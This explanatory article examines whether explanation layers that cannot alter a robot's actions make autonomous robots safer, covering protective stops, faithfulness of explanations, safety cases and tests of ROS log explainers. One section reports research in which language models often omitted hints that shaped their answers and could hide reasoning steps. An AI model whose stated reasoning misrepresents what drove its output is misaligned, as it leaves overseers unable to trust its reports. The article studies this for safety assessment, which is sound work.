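# Do parallel explanation layers make autonomous robots safer?

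## Robot control, explanation layers and safety assurance

An autonomous robot, such as a driverless warehouse truck, delivery robot or self-driving car, senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves without anyone steering it. Some also have a component that describes their behaviour in words, such as "slowing down, pedestrian ahead". If that component reads the robot's data but cannot change what the robot does, it is a *parallel explanation layer*. One claim for such a layer is that it makes the robot more transparent, because people can read what it is doing. A stronger claim is that the explanations are evidence that the robot is safe. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how robots work and what safety engineers mean by "safe".

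### One cycle of a warehouse robot

Take a driverless truck that carries a pallet down a warehouse aisle at 1.5 metres per second. A person steps out from between two racks, four metres ahead. (The numbers are illustrative; the parts are ordinary ones.)

The truck's computer runs a *control loop*, repeatedly sensing, deciding and moving, say, ten times a second. Perception software turns the latest camera image and laser range readings into a short description of the scene: racks on both sides, a person 4.0 metres away, walking across. The *planner* uses this description and the truck's speed and destination to choose the next movement. A typical planner compares several *trajectories*, which are sequences of planned positions over the next few seconds. It gives each one penalties for lateness, jerky braking and, much more heavily, passing close to a person, then chooses the one with the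 lowest total penalty.

Here the best-scoring trajectory brakes gently, at 0.5 metres per second squared. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the truck needs 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2.25 metres and stops 1.75 metres short of where the person stepped out. Motor control converts the trajectory into currents for the wheel motors and adjusts them using the measured wheel speed. A tenth of a second later, the truck has moved about 15 centimetres and the cycle runs again on fresh data. If the person has walked on by then, the planner can cancel the stop.

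All of this depends on perception detecting the person. The truck has a separate way of stopping if perception misses them. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international standard for driverless trucks, distinguishes a *protective stop*, which a protective device triggers, from an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand. One such device is the "virtual bumper", a non-contact sensor with one or more detection zones. The automatic stop that people loosely call an emergency stop is therefore a protective stop under the standard.

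The *Mobile Robot HD Safety Manual*, which covers one commercial model, describes how such a stop works alongside the control loop. Normally the robot reacts to an obstacle by slowing, stopping if necessary, and planning a way around it. When its safety lasers detect an obstacle it cannot avoid, they trigger a protective stop: the robot slows at the maximum allowed rate, cuts power to its motors and engages the brakes. It then waits at least two seconds, checks that it has room to manoeuvre and resumes moving without help. After someone presses the emergency stop button, a person has to resolve the problem and restart the robot.

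If the example truck's laser zone reaches 1.2 metres ahead and hard braking gives 1.5 metres per second squared, the truck needs 0.75 metres to stop. That leaves 0.45 metres, or about a third of a second, for the system to react. The stop deliberately doesn't depend on the planner's description of the scene. This separation guards against what ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the general standard for machine design, calls common cause failures, in which a single cause disables several parts that engineers would otherwise treat as independent. For example, glare that disabled the planner's camera would also disable a backup that relied on that camera. In its documentation for outdoor ground vehicles, Clearpath Robotics guarantees no level of safety for its software or for hardware without a safety rating, and it describes safety-rated parts such as laser scanners as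 the usual way to reduce the risk.

*Control authority* is the power to stop, block or change a robot's action. In this truck, the planner, the protective stop and anyone within reach of the button have control authority, and the protective stop can override the planner.

### Robots that run on one large network

The truck so far has separate modules that pass a readable description between them. Many newer robots, especially arms that handle objects, replace most of this with a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes images and text and outputs robot actions, often with text as well. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys these models. They are usually built on a vision-language model that has already been trained on a great many images and sentences. RT-2, a milestone in the survey's history of the field, extended the output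 of such a model to include "action tokens". Tokens are the units that a language model outputs in sequence. An action token stands for a small part of a movement's range, such as turning the wrist by three to four degrees, so the network produces movements the same way it produces words. Other models output continuous values, which gives smoother motion but is harder to learn.

A network of this kind can print a reason for its action with little extra engineering. Its computation is much harder to inspect than the truck's list of trajectories and costs, and Xu and colleagues describe most such models as black boxes that offer little insight into how they work. Fluent text is therefore not evidence that the text influenced the movement.

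### Three ways to add words

Suppose the warehouse's owner now wants the truck to provide explanations of what it does. Engineers can design this in at least three ways, which differ in where the system generates the explanation relative to the path from the sensors to the wheels.

A parallel explanation layer sits beside that path. It receives copies of the camera images, the detected objects, the planned trajectory and the wheel speeds, and writes sentences to a screen or a log file. It sends nothing back to the planner, the motors or the brakes, so if it crashes or prints nonsense, the truck drives exactly as before. The sentences can affect the motors only if a person reads them and acts on them, and in that case the person has the control authority.

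Such layers differ considerably in how deeply they read the control system. One might receive only the camera image and the truck's movements, roughly what a bystander sees. Another might receive the planner's cost for every trajectory it rejected. In vision-language-action models, the shallow version amounts to prompting a model to caption the robot's actions after the fact. Xu and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation and regard it as separate from the core decision process. As an example of the deep version, they cite DIARC-OpenVLA, whose developers trained probes, simple linear functions that translate activity inside the network into symbols describing the state of the task. These probes read the network that controls the robot, but they don't alter it or influence its actions.

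A *reasoning-first controller* takes in the camera images and the instruction, then writes its *stated reasoning*, which papers usually call chain of thought, such as "person crossing, aisle too narrow to pass, stop". It then computes the action with that text among its inputs. The text can therefore affect how the robot moves, but in the usual design the images also feed into the action directly, so the architecture alone doesn't show how much influence the text has, if any. Among the models that Xu and colleagues describe, Diffusion-VLA conditions its action generator on natural-language reasoning, and ECoT writes step-by-step rationales that a user can correct in plain language. Research on reasoning in robot models has continued through 2026, with *ThinkingVLA* (2026) on manipulation and *ARC* (2026) on general-purpose robot models.

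A stricter design, called a concept bottleneck, closes the bypass. Perception reduces the scene to a small set of named quantities, such as *person in path* (from 0 to 1), *distance to nearest obstacle* and *clear on the left*. The decision stage receives only these, so every command it sends to the motors must come from them. The explanation reports the same numbers, for instance that the truck stopped because *person in path* was 0.97. The drawback is that anything without a name is lost, so a truck with no concept for spilled oil cannot plan around it. GraSP-VLA is a similar design that converts images into symbolic states and plans over those symbols. Xu and colleagues call it inherently interpretable.

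That phrase overstates what the wiring guarantees. Designers choose the names, and after training the number labelled *person in path* may turn out to respond to high-visibility vests. The readout then reports the number correctly but misdescribes what is in the aisle. In all three designs, the laser scanner can also stop the truck on its own, so an explanation that draws only on the planner's side will miss the cause of every protective stop.

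### Transparent, plausible, faithful

Transparency has a more exact meaning in robotics than in ordinary speech. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) uses a definition that Lyons proposed in 2013: "accurate perceptions of the robot's ability, intent, and situational constraint." In the warehouse, this would mean that the person in the aisle correctly believes that the truck can detect people at four metres, that it is about to stop, and that a full pallet lengthens the stop. The robot does not have to disclose everything to be transparent in this sense. Scheutz and colleagues point out that too much detail about inner workings can leave the listener with a worse understanding than a short message would.

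Scheutz and colleagues also argue that systems that cannot introspect on their own functioning, in which they include deep neural networks, can be "deceptive" when they rationalise their behaviour afterwards, because nothing guarantees that the stated reason drove the behaviour. They build a competing robot architecture and promote its capacity for introspection, so the contrast favours their own work. The missing guarantee is still a real problem, and research on language software describes it precisely.

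*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. It can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a separate "generator" that learns from human-written explanations and then outputs text about another model's decision. This training favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. Many parallel explanation layers would fit this description closely.

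In the warehouse, an explanation layer could hide a failure of the person detector. For example, the detector might miss a person standing half hidden behind a rack four metres ahead, just as a loose strip of pallet wrap hangs into the laser zone and trips a protective stop. The explanation layer receives a camera image with a person in it and a wheel speed of zero, and prints "Stopped for a person in the aisle". Any supervisor would accept this, because there is a person and the truck did stop, but the pallet wrap caused the stop. The planner had no person in its data and would have driven on, with the laser scanner as the only remaining protection. The log would still record a success for the person detector.

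A careful reader would not have caught this, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers in general cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They are just as wary of the seemingly more practical test of whether people do their jobs better with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the system when it highlights words, and their performance improves, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

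Evidence about an explanation's faithfulness comes from comparing it with the machine. One method in Jacovi and Goldberg's survey, erasure, deletes the part of the input that the explanation treats as important and checks whether the decision changes. For the truck, an engineer could paint the person out of the recorded camera image, replay the scene with the recorded laser data, and find that the truck still stops. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to designs reputed to be inherently interpretable, and treat that reputation as a claim until someone has tested it. The standard therefore applies to reasoning-first controllers and concept bottlenecks as well as captions.

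They propose degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or kinds of input, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and a strict yes-or-no standard would fail every method. For example, "Stopped for a person" omits the costs of all the rejected trajectories but can still be faithful enough for a shift supervisor. Their paper is an opinion piece about language software and contains no robot experiments, but the distinction doesn't depend on anything specific to language, so it applies unchanged to a truck.

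### Hazards, risk reduction and the safety case

The basic terms of safety engineering do not mention explanations. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, such as a heavy truck moving near people. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe machine still carries some risk. The guide discourages "safe" as an adjective because readers take it as a promise of no risk, and it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

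*Risk reduction* means eliminating hazards or lowering the risk, and ISO/IEC rank the ways of doing it. Inherently safe design comes first: a slower truck, or a layout that keeps people and trucks apart. Guards and protective devices come next, and the laser scanner belongs with these. Information for users comes last, and the guide does not allow it to stand in for the other two. A running commentary on a screen is probably closest to information for users, and the draft machinery standard from ISO observes that such measures work only when the user carries them out. (The revision was still out for public comment until mid-September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it.)

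The same draft defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. The protective stop meets this definition, but a parallel explanation layer meets it only if someone relies on its text to decide when to step in.

*Safety assurance* means showing that the risk is low enough. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper about the British military standard of that name, says the main difficulty is judging whether the evidence is sufficient to assure safety to the required level. The usual way to show this is with a *safety case*. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. At a minimum, the evidence must show, among other things, that the system meets its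 safety requirements or that adequate mitigation covers the gaps, that the requirements are valid and match the system as built, and that the people in key roles were competent.

One claim in the safety case might be that the truck will not strike a person in the aisle at a harmful speed. The supporting evidence would include measured stopping distances at full load, tests of the laser zone with targets at different heights, and an analysis of what happens when the scanner loses power. The case is also specific to the "given environment". ISO's truck standard does not cover the additional hazards of public zones or public roads, so a good case for a warehouse with trained staff provides little evidence that the truck would be safe in a shopping centre.

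### Three separate questions

Three questions about an explanation are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether it helps someone, and whether it justifies a claim that the robot is safe. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A complete printout of the planner's costs is true but useless to a person with half a second to get out of the way. The random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined help their users even though they are false. If the truck drives past the half-hidden person and its log reads "Did not slow: no person detected", that account may be entirely faithful and would help an engineer find the fault, but it is evidence against the truck's safety.

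Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Checking whether an explanation is true requires tests on the machine, checking whether it helps people requires tests with people, and a safety claim requires an argument from measured behaviour to tolerable risk. Explanations can be used in a safety argument only to support a stated claim. For example, before the owner can use the truck's logs to show that its person detector works, somebody has to show that "Stopped for a person" appears when the detector found a person, and not when a strip of pallet wrap tripped the scanner.

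## What an explanation without control can and cannot change

Whether a parallel explanation layer can make a robot safer depends partly on how it is connected to the rest of the system, which can be analyzed without experiments. Let *o* be the observation (the truck's camera images, laser readings and speed), *a* the action the control loop chooses, and *z* the explanatory text.

### Replacing the text

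In a truck with a parallel layer, the planner computes the action from the observation, *a* = *f*(*o*). The layer computes the text from the observation, the action and whatever planner data *m* it receives, *z* = *g*(*o*, *a*, *m*). If an engineer intercepts the sentence "Slowing, person ahead" and substitutes "Aisle clear", the truck brakes exactly as it would have done, because *z* is not an input to *f*. Text and motion will still agree most of the time because both derive from the same observation, not because the text affects the motion.

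A reasoning-first controller instead draws the text from the observation first, *z* ~ *p*(*z* | *o*), and then draws the action from the observation and the text, *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *o*, *z*). *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the same two steps to describe a language model that writes its reasoning and then answers. Replacing *z* can now change *a*, but it doesn't have to. At one extreme, *p*(*a* | *o*, *z*) = *p*(*a* | *o*), and the stated reasoning has no effect on the action. Only experiments on a particular controller can show how much the text affects its actions.

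A parallel explanation layer can lower the risk only if a person or another machine reads its text and acts differently as a result.

### Three routes to lower risk

That can happen in three ways: a supervisor intervenes in time, an engineer repairs the fault, or an automatic check blocks the action.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a supervisor reduces risk only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. An explanation can supply some of the knowledge. Someone who reads the truck's commentary in an office without a stop button is what the paper calls "a mere observer" and cannot prevent an accident.

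A button doesn't help a supervisor who has no time to press it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates a supervisor's ability to act from whether intervening is feasible in the situation. When the robot's own computer has to write the explanation, time can run out before it finishes the sentence. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small language model on an Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots, runs at 10.0 tokens a second when the board is otherwise idle and 5.9 when it is also handling 30 camera frames a second.

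The warehouse truck is moving at 1.5 metres per second with a person four metres ahead. If its explanation is 12 tokens long, generating it at 5.9 tokens a second takes about two seconds, during which the truck covers about 3.05 metres. Hard braking takes 0.75 metres. That leaves 0.2 metres, or roughly an eighth of a second, for the supervisor to finish reading and press the button. Even on an idle board the margin is just under a second, so a supervisor who can see the aisle would do better to ignore the screen.

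Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, suggest giving less detail in an emergency, so that reading doesn't take up time needed to avert the danger. But a one-word explanation works as an alarm, and a buzzer wired to the person detector would sound sooner. Written explanations suit slower hazards, such as a truck about to start a two-minute drive to a loading bay that staff have closed.

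The engineer has days or weeks to act on an explanation, and one repair prevents every later occurrence of the same fault. One research team found that its neural network for reading x-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient. Even Rudin (2018), whose *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is a well-known attack on after-the-fact explanation, says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

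An engineer can also ask questions before the robot acts. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a design, which they had yet to build, for a rover that inspects drums of nuclear waste. When an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain waypoint, the explainer has the decision-making software evaluate that instruction without carrying it out, then reports that the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rules allow. The design isn't purely parallel, because the explainer can trigger the decision-making software.

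A false explanation does more damage when an engineer relies on it than when a supervisor does. A supervisor who looks up because of a wrong sentence may still see the person in the aisle, while an engineer may spend a week on the wrong component. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. The car's text reports "no obstacles ahead", so the engineers look for a missed detection when the fault is a wrong label.

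An automatic check is faster than either person. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) describes runtime monitors that observe a component's inputs and outputs, predict whether the outputs could lead to a safety violation, and raise a warning that keeps those outputs from reaching the rest of the system. The prediction must come early enough for the system or its user to respond. A monitor could also check explanations and block any trajectory that maintains speed when the explanation mentions a person ahead.

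With such a monitor, the final action is *c*(*a*, *z*), where *c* is the check. Replacing the text can change what the truck does, so the explanation is now part of a safety function. The truck stops unnecessarily if the layer invents a pedestrian, and the check lets it continue if the layer omits a real one. Designers would have to test the text generator as part of that safety function, and they might reasonably ask why the check doesn't read the detector's numbers directly.

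### The supervisor's contribution in numbers

The supervisor route has several steps, and the layer prevents harm only when all of them succeed. A small calculation, using only assumed figures, illustrates how quickly the benefit shrinks.

Suppose the robot makes 100 hazardous decisions and the supervisor, watching without any explanation, catches 40 of them. The layer's text exposes the fault in 60% of the other 60, or 36. The supervisor reads the text in time for 30% of those 36, or 10.8, and acts correctly on 80% of those. The layer therefore helps the supervisor correct 60 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 8.64 more decisions.

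The explanation also does some harm, because a confident "Path clear" can persuade a supervisor to ignore something that looked wrong. Suppose the supervisor misses 4 of the original 40 hazardous decisions for this reason. The supervisor then catches 40 + 8.6 − 4 = 44.6, so about 55 get through instead of 60.

Changing only the share that the supervisor reads in time gives:

| Read in time | Saved by the layer | Lost to false reassurance | Hazardous decisions remaining |
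|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 4 | 61.1 |
| 30% | 8.6 | 4 | 55.4 |
| 60% | 17.3 | 4 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 25.9 | 4 | 38.1 |

If the supervisor reads less than about 14% of the explanations in time, the layer makes things worse than having no layer. Raising this share helps most because it is the smallest of the three percentages. With the other two figures unchanged, 35.2 hazardous decisions would remain if the supervisor read every explanation in time, compared with 49.6 if the text exposed every fault and 53.2 if the supervisor always responded correctly to the text. On these assumptions, a developer with a limited budget would gain more from earlier and shorter messages than from a more accurate explainer.

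The multiplication also leaves out some dependence between the steps. The hazards that develop fastest are probably the most dangerous and also leave the least time for reading, so an average of 30% could include a figure near zero for the worst cases. The amount of false reassurance is also a guess, and at 9 of the original 40 it would cancel the whole benefit. Only experiments with people can supply these figures.

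For comparison, suppose 20 of the 100 hazardous decisions come from one fault, a detector that misses people half hidden behind racks. An engineer who uses the log to find and fix this fault prevents all 20 in the next hundred, and nobody has to read an explanation in time to intervene, but the fix comes only after the first hundred have happened.

### What separation protects, and what it doesn't

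Engineers have good reason to keep the explanation out of the control loop. Language models sometimes invent things, and an invented "Aisle clear" could affect the brakes in a reasoning-first controller but not in a parallel layer. Engineers can also add a parallel layer to a working truck, or upgrade the layer later, without changing the planner, so the evidence they have gathered about the planner's behaviour remains valid.

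This argument assumes that the layer is separate, but the wiring diagram for text and commands doesn't show every connection, most obviously shared sensors. If the layer uses the planner's camera, glare can hide a person from both systems, and the supervisor reads "Path clear" when a warning would matter. The truck's laser scanner guards against this kind of common cause failure.

Both detectors fail together much more often when their misses are correlated. Suppose the planner's detector and the layer's detector each miss one person in 100. If the misses were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 encounters. If the layer also misses half of the people whom the planner misses, both fail once in 200 encounters, which is 50 times as often.

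Separate sensors would not remove the problem if both components ran the same or closely related neural networks, because the explanation layer could repeat the controller's error and appear to confirm it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of many language models, including 349 in its largest dataset. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they shared a developer or an architecture. One related pair agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading both components may make each more accurate but worse at catching the other's mistakes. The study did not test robots, but many robot models and explanation layers start from the same kind of pretrained network.

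In the supervisor calculation, shared blind spots reduce the proportion of faults that the text exposes. If that proportion falls from 60% to 20%, the layer saves 2.9 decisions and loses 4.

A less obvious way an explanation layer can affect a robot is by slowing its other software. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran a language model on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer whose main processor and graphics chip share memory. They ran routine robot software on the main processor, including programs that map nearby obstacles and estimate distances from two cameras. These tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while the language model was generating text. The slowdown disappeared on a server whose graphics chip has its own memory.

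The cause is memory traffic. An 8-billion-parameter model reads about 15 gigabytes for each token, while one run of a robot task moves at most 1.6 gigabytes. The recurring tasks have deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds. A program that normally takes 40 milliseconds could take 68 to 100 and deliver its obstacle map late.

*EdgePace* (Mei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a Jetson board, another NVIDIA computer common in robots. A task that processed images from four cameras missed 18.33% of its deadlines when a small language model ran beside it. A simple first-come, first-served schedule cut the misses to 3.56%, but slowed the language model to 1.6 tokens a second, and all of its output arrived too late to be useful. The paper's scheduler reduced missed deadlines by 24.1% to 96.1%, depending on the device and the task, and kept most of the language model's speed.

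Replacing one sentence of an explanation with another does not change the robot's action, but switching the whole explanation layer on or off can. When a truck's explanation layer fails, the truck can be relied on to drive exactly as before only if the layer has its own computer and memory and receives data through a link that it cannot slow down or write to. This extra hardware is a substantial burden on a small battery-powered robot.

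### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Even if the layer is fully separate and someone has time to read it, the text still has to be right about the controller. Rudin argues in a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that when a second model explains a first one that nobody understands, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched everything the original computes, it would equal the original, and the opaque model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

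For a robot, an explanation layer's average accuracy may be even less informative. If one decision in a thousand is hazardous, the layer could misdescribe every hazardous decision and still describe 99.9% of decisions correctly.

An explanation that agrees well with a system's behaviour may also give the wrong reasons for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race. Likewise, the explanation "Stopped for a person" would usually match the behaviour of a truck that in fact stops for high-visibility vests.

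Rudin recommends using models that people can understand without a separate explainer. For data with meaningful, structured features, Rudin calls it a myth that such models are less accurate. A model with three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Pairing an opaque model with a separate explainer also gives engineers two models to troubleshoot.

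This evidence transfers only partly to robots, because it comes from tables with columns such as age and prior offences, while robots use camera images. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, though she expects some forms of it to be possible without reducing accuracy. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues also reject after-the-fact rationales. They built simulated search robots that display their reasoning from an explicit knowledge base, but the displays leave out what drives the robots' movement, because learned components control it.

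"Must be wrong" is also too strong if faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, compare post-hoc explanations to idealised scientific models, which are false but still help people understand and predict. They cite studies in which approximate explanations helped people anticipate a system's outputs or overrule its mistakes, and acknowledge others in which explanations increased overreliance. The doctors they discuss have time to weigh a scan against an explanation, so their defence fits the engineer better than the supervisor.

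Models designed to be interpretable can also give unfaithful explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that researchers later found this problem in many such designs. One example is attention, the part of a network that weights its inputs, which researchers had treated as a readable record of what mattered. Rudin's argument is still a good reason to prefer a simple controller where one works equally well.

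### When the model writes its own reasons

Barez and colleagues argue that the reasoning a language model writes before it answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, even though it may seem to escape Rudin's objection because no second model is involved. They say a faithful explanation must be sound, cover the relevant causes, and be causally relevant. They test causal relevance by reversing a statement in the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the statement was not a reason for it.

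Barez and colleagues describe several ways a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer. In one experiment, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the suggestion in only about 25% and 39% of the cases where it influenced them. In another example, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then continues with the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction. Barez and colleagues suggest that this happens because these networks compute along many paths at once, while a written argument follows one. In their sample of 1,000 papers that used written reasoning, 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

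A parallel layer always fails the causal-relevance test because changing its text cannot alter the action. Taken literally, the test is too harsh on a component meant to report. A speedometer can be accurate even though changing the number on its dial doesn't change the car's speed. A fairer test is erasure, which means deleting the person from the planner's data and checking whether both the stop and the sentence disappear. A layer that reads the planner's internal data could pass, but one that just captions the camera image would pass only by luck because it has no access to the planner's reasons.

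Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between causal and faithful reasoning. Reasoning is causal if changing it changes the answer, but causal reasoning can still be unfaithful if it leaves out other influences on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that much of the evidence comes from counting incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They repeated the planted-hint experiments on smaller models and, as expected, at least 80% of the explanations failed because they didn't mention the hint. But in some models, more than half of these explanations counted as faithful on other tests, for example because removing a reasoning step changed the answer. Sampling more explanations helped in some cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made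 little difference, so incompleteness doesn't explain all the failures.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) offers a stronger defence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave models clues too complicated to use without writing out the steps. In 21,272 runs, it found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the steps and its use of a clue. An automatic reader of the text detected clue use 99.3% of the time across all clues, including easy ones, and wrongly flagged about 4% of runs without a clue.

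METR's result about complicated clues depends on the model needing its text to reach the answer. A controller never needs the text of a parallel layer, so the result doesn't support such a layer. It may apply to a reasoning-first robot that has to plan a long sequence of steps, such as clearing a blocked aisle in the right order. Braking for a pedestrian is more like one of METR's easy clues, which models could use without writing anything down and often didn't mention. METR's reader still caught those, but it had a long attempt at a mathematics problem to examine, which contains much more evidence than a short explanation like "Person ahead, braking."

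## Parallel explanation layers that have been built and tested

Since 2024, robotics groups have built many parallel explanation layers, and nearly all report encouraging results. How much those results mean depends on what the researchers checked the explanations against. Some compared them with the robot's own records, and others asked people to rate them. A few measured faithfulness, which requires comparing the explanation with the actual cause of the behaviour. They usually had to produce that cause themselves, for example by plugging the robot into its charger and then asking why it wouldn't move.

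### From log messages to an answer

*Explaining Autonomy* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that several later papers build on or use as a baseline. It works on robots that run the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework. *ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) cites an estimate that 55% of the commercial robots shipped in 2024 contained at least some ROS software. In ROS, separate programs called nodes exchange data over named channels. Nodes also write short text messages about their work to a shared log, which the explanation layer reads.

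Suppose the warehouse truck stops and the supervisor asks, "Why did you stop?" The log holds thousands of entries, including these invented ones:

| Time | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.1 | Navigation | Following path to bay 3 |
| 14:02:08.3 | Sensor check | No laser scan for 0.5 seconds |
| 14:02:08.4 | Navigation | Scan data too old, stopping |
| 14:02:08.9 | Camera description | Empty aisle, racks on both sides |

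The code for *explainable_ros* is public, and its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its parts. An embedding model converts each log message into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the supervisor's question in the same way and fetches the closest messages. A second model, the reranker, scores those messages again for relevance. A language model then receives the question with the highest-scoring messages and writes the answer, perhaps "I stopped because the laser scans stopped arriving."

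The camera description in the last row comes from an optional vision-language model, which describes the current image every five seconds and adds the description to the log. The truck covers 7.5 metres between descriptions, and a person could cross the aisle in that time without appearing in any of them. Otherwise the layer has access only to what programmers chose to log, so it can't report the planner's rejected trajectories unless someone wrote code to log them.

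Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues tested the design on a navigation task from the European Robotics League, a competition for social robots, and surveyed technical users about the quality of the explanations. The same research group then added a recorder in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2024). The robot stores short codes computed from its records on a public blockchain, so that anyone can detect later changes to the records. Another module filters out irrelevant messages before they reach the language model. People and language models evaluated the explanations for correctness, helpfulness and coherence in three navigation scenarios that included events such as cancelled goals and detours around obstacles.

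The tamper-proofing would matter to an accident investigator because it protects the log from later edits, but it can't help with a cause that was never logged. Raters are unlikely to notice such an omission, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. In *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Scheltinga observes that language models reading robot logs often fail to give good answers consistently, and tries further training as a remedy.

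### Right about the events, wrong about the cause

Suppose the answer about the truck continues, "The scanner has probably failed or lost its connection." The answer's first sentence was correct and every entry in the log supports it, but this second sentence is wrong. The scanner is working, and a program between it and the navigation software is blocking its messages. That program writes nothing to the log, so retrieval can't find it. Maintenance staff replace the scanner, but the truck stops again an hour later.

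Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana deliberately created this situation in a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. They produced six faults by inserting a program that dropped, delayed or corrupted its laser or camera messages, and a seventh by shutting down a node. Their system, ROS Help Desk, reads the logs, checks the sensor data for missing or invalid readings, and can inspect the robot's source code. It diagnosed each fault five times.

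The reports were right about the type of error in 89% of cases and the data channel in 97%. A separate language model, Claude, marked how well they identified the true cause on a ten-point scale. They scored 18% on average, and zero on all three camera faults. Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana did not treat this as a main measure, because a program built to inject faults is unlike anything in ordinary use. That is a fair point, and 18% is a poor estimate of how such a system would do in a real warehouse. But the causes of real faults can also go unrecorded. For example, an overloaded computer delays messages without recording why, and Zhang and Ma's measurements suggest that the explanation layer's own language model could cause the overload.

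The user ratings don't measure whether the diagnosis was correct. Three people who work with ROS every day tried the system on corrupted camera images, one of the faults for which it scored zero on identifying the true cause, and gave it an average of 4 out of 5. They may well have been right to like it, since knowing which channel is faulty saves a lot of searching.

ROS Help Desk did better at detection. It detected all seven kinds of fault without prompting, while ROSA, the assistant it extends, found only two even when asked. The perfect score is less surprising because the sensor check tests for missing and invalid data, which most of the injected faults produced. The system is also not strictly parallel, since it gains some control authority when a user presses a button to have it carry out a repair.

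### A separate explainer for each component

Giving one language model the logs of the whole robot may be part of the difficulty. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each component of a home-assistance robot its own explainer. A language model explains navigation using the navigation logs. A causal model explains the routine in which the robot asks a person for help, and identifies what would have had to be different for the routine to succeed. The speech explainer uses a fixed template to report the one failure it covers, an utterance that runs too long. A selector looks for a component that failed and sends the question to its explainer. If nothing failed, a language model chooses the explainer.

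The researchers then arranged 20 situations on a real robot. They put obstacles in its path, shortened time limits, gave it faulty plans and plugged it into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. They used three versions of each task and three ways of asking the question, which produced 180 explanations from each method. They knew the cause in each case because they had set it up. Three of them marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced each one.

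| Method | Named the cause | Included a false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer, chosen by the selector | 97% | 7% | 1.73 s |
| One language model reading all the data | 73% | 28% | 7.86 s |
| All explainers, merged by a language model | 92% | 32% | 10.05 s |

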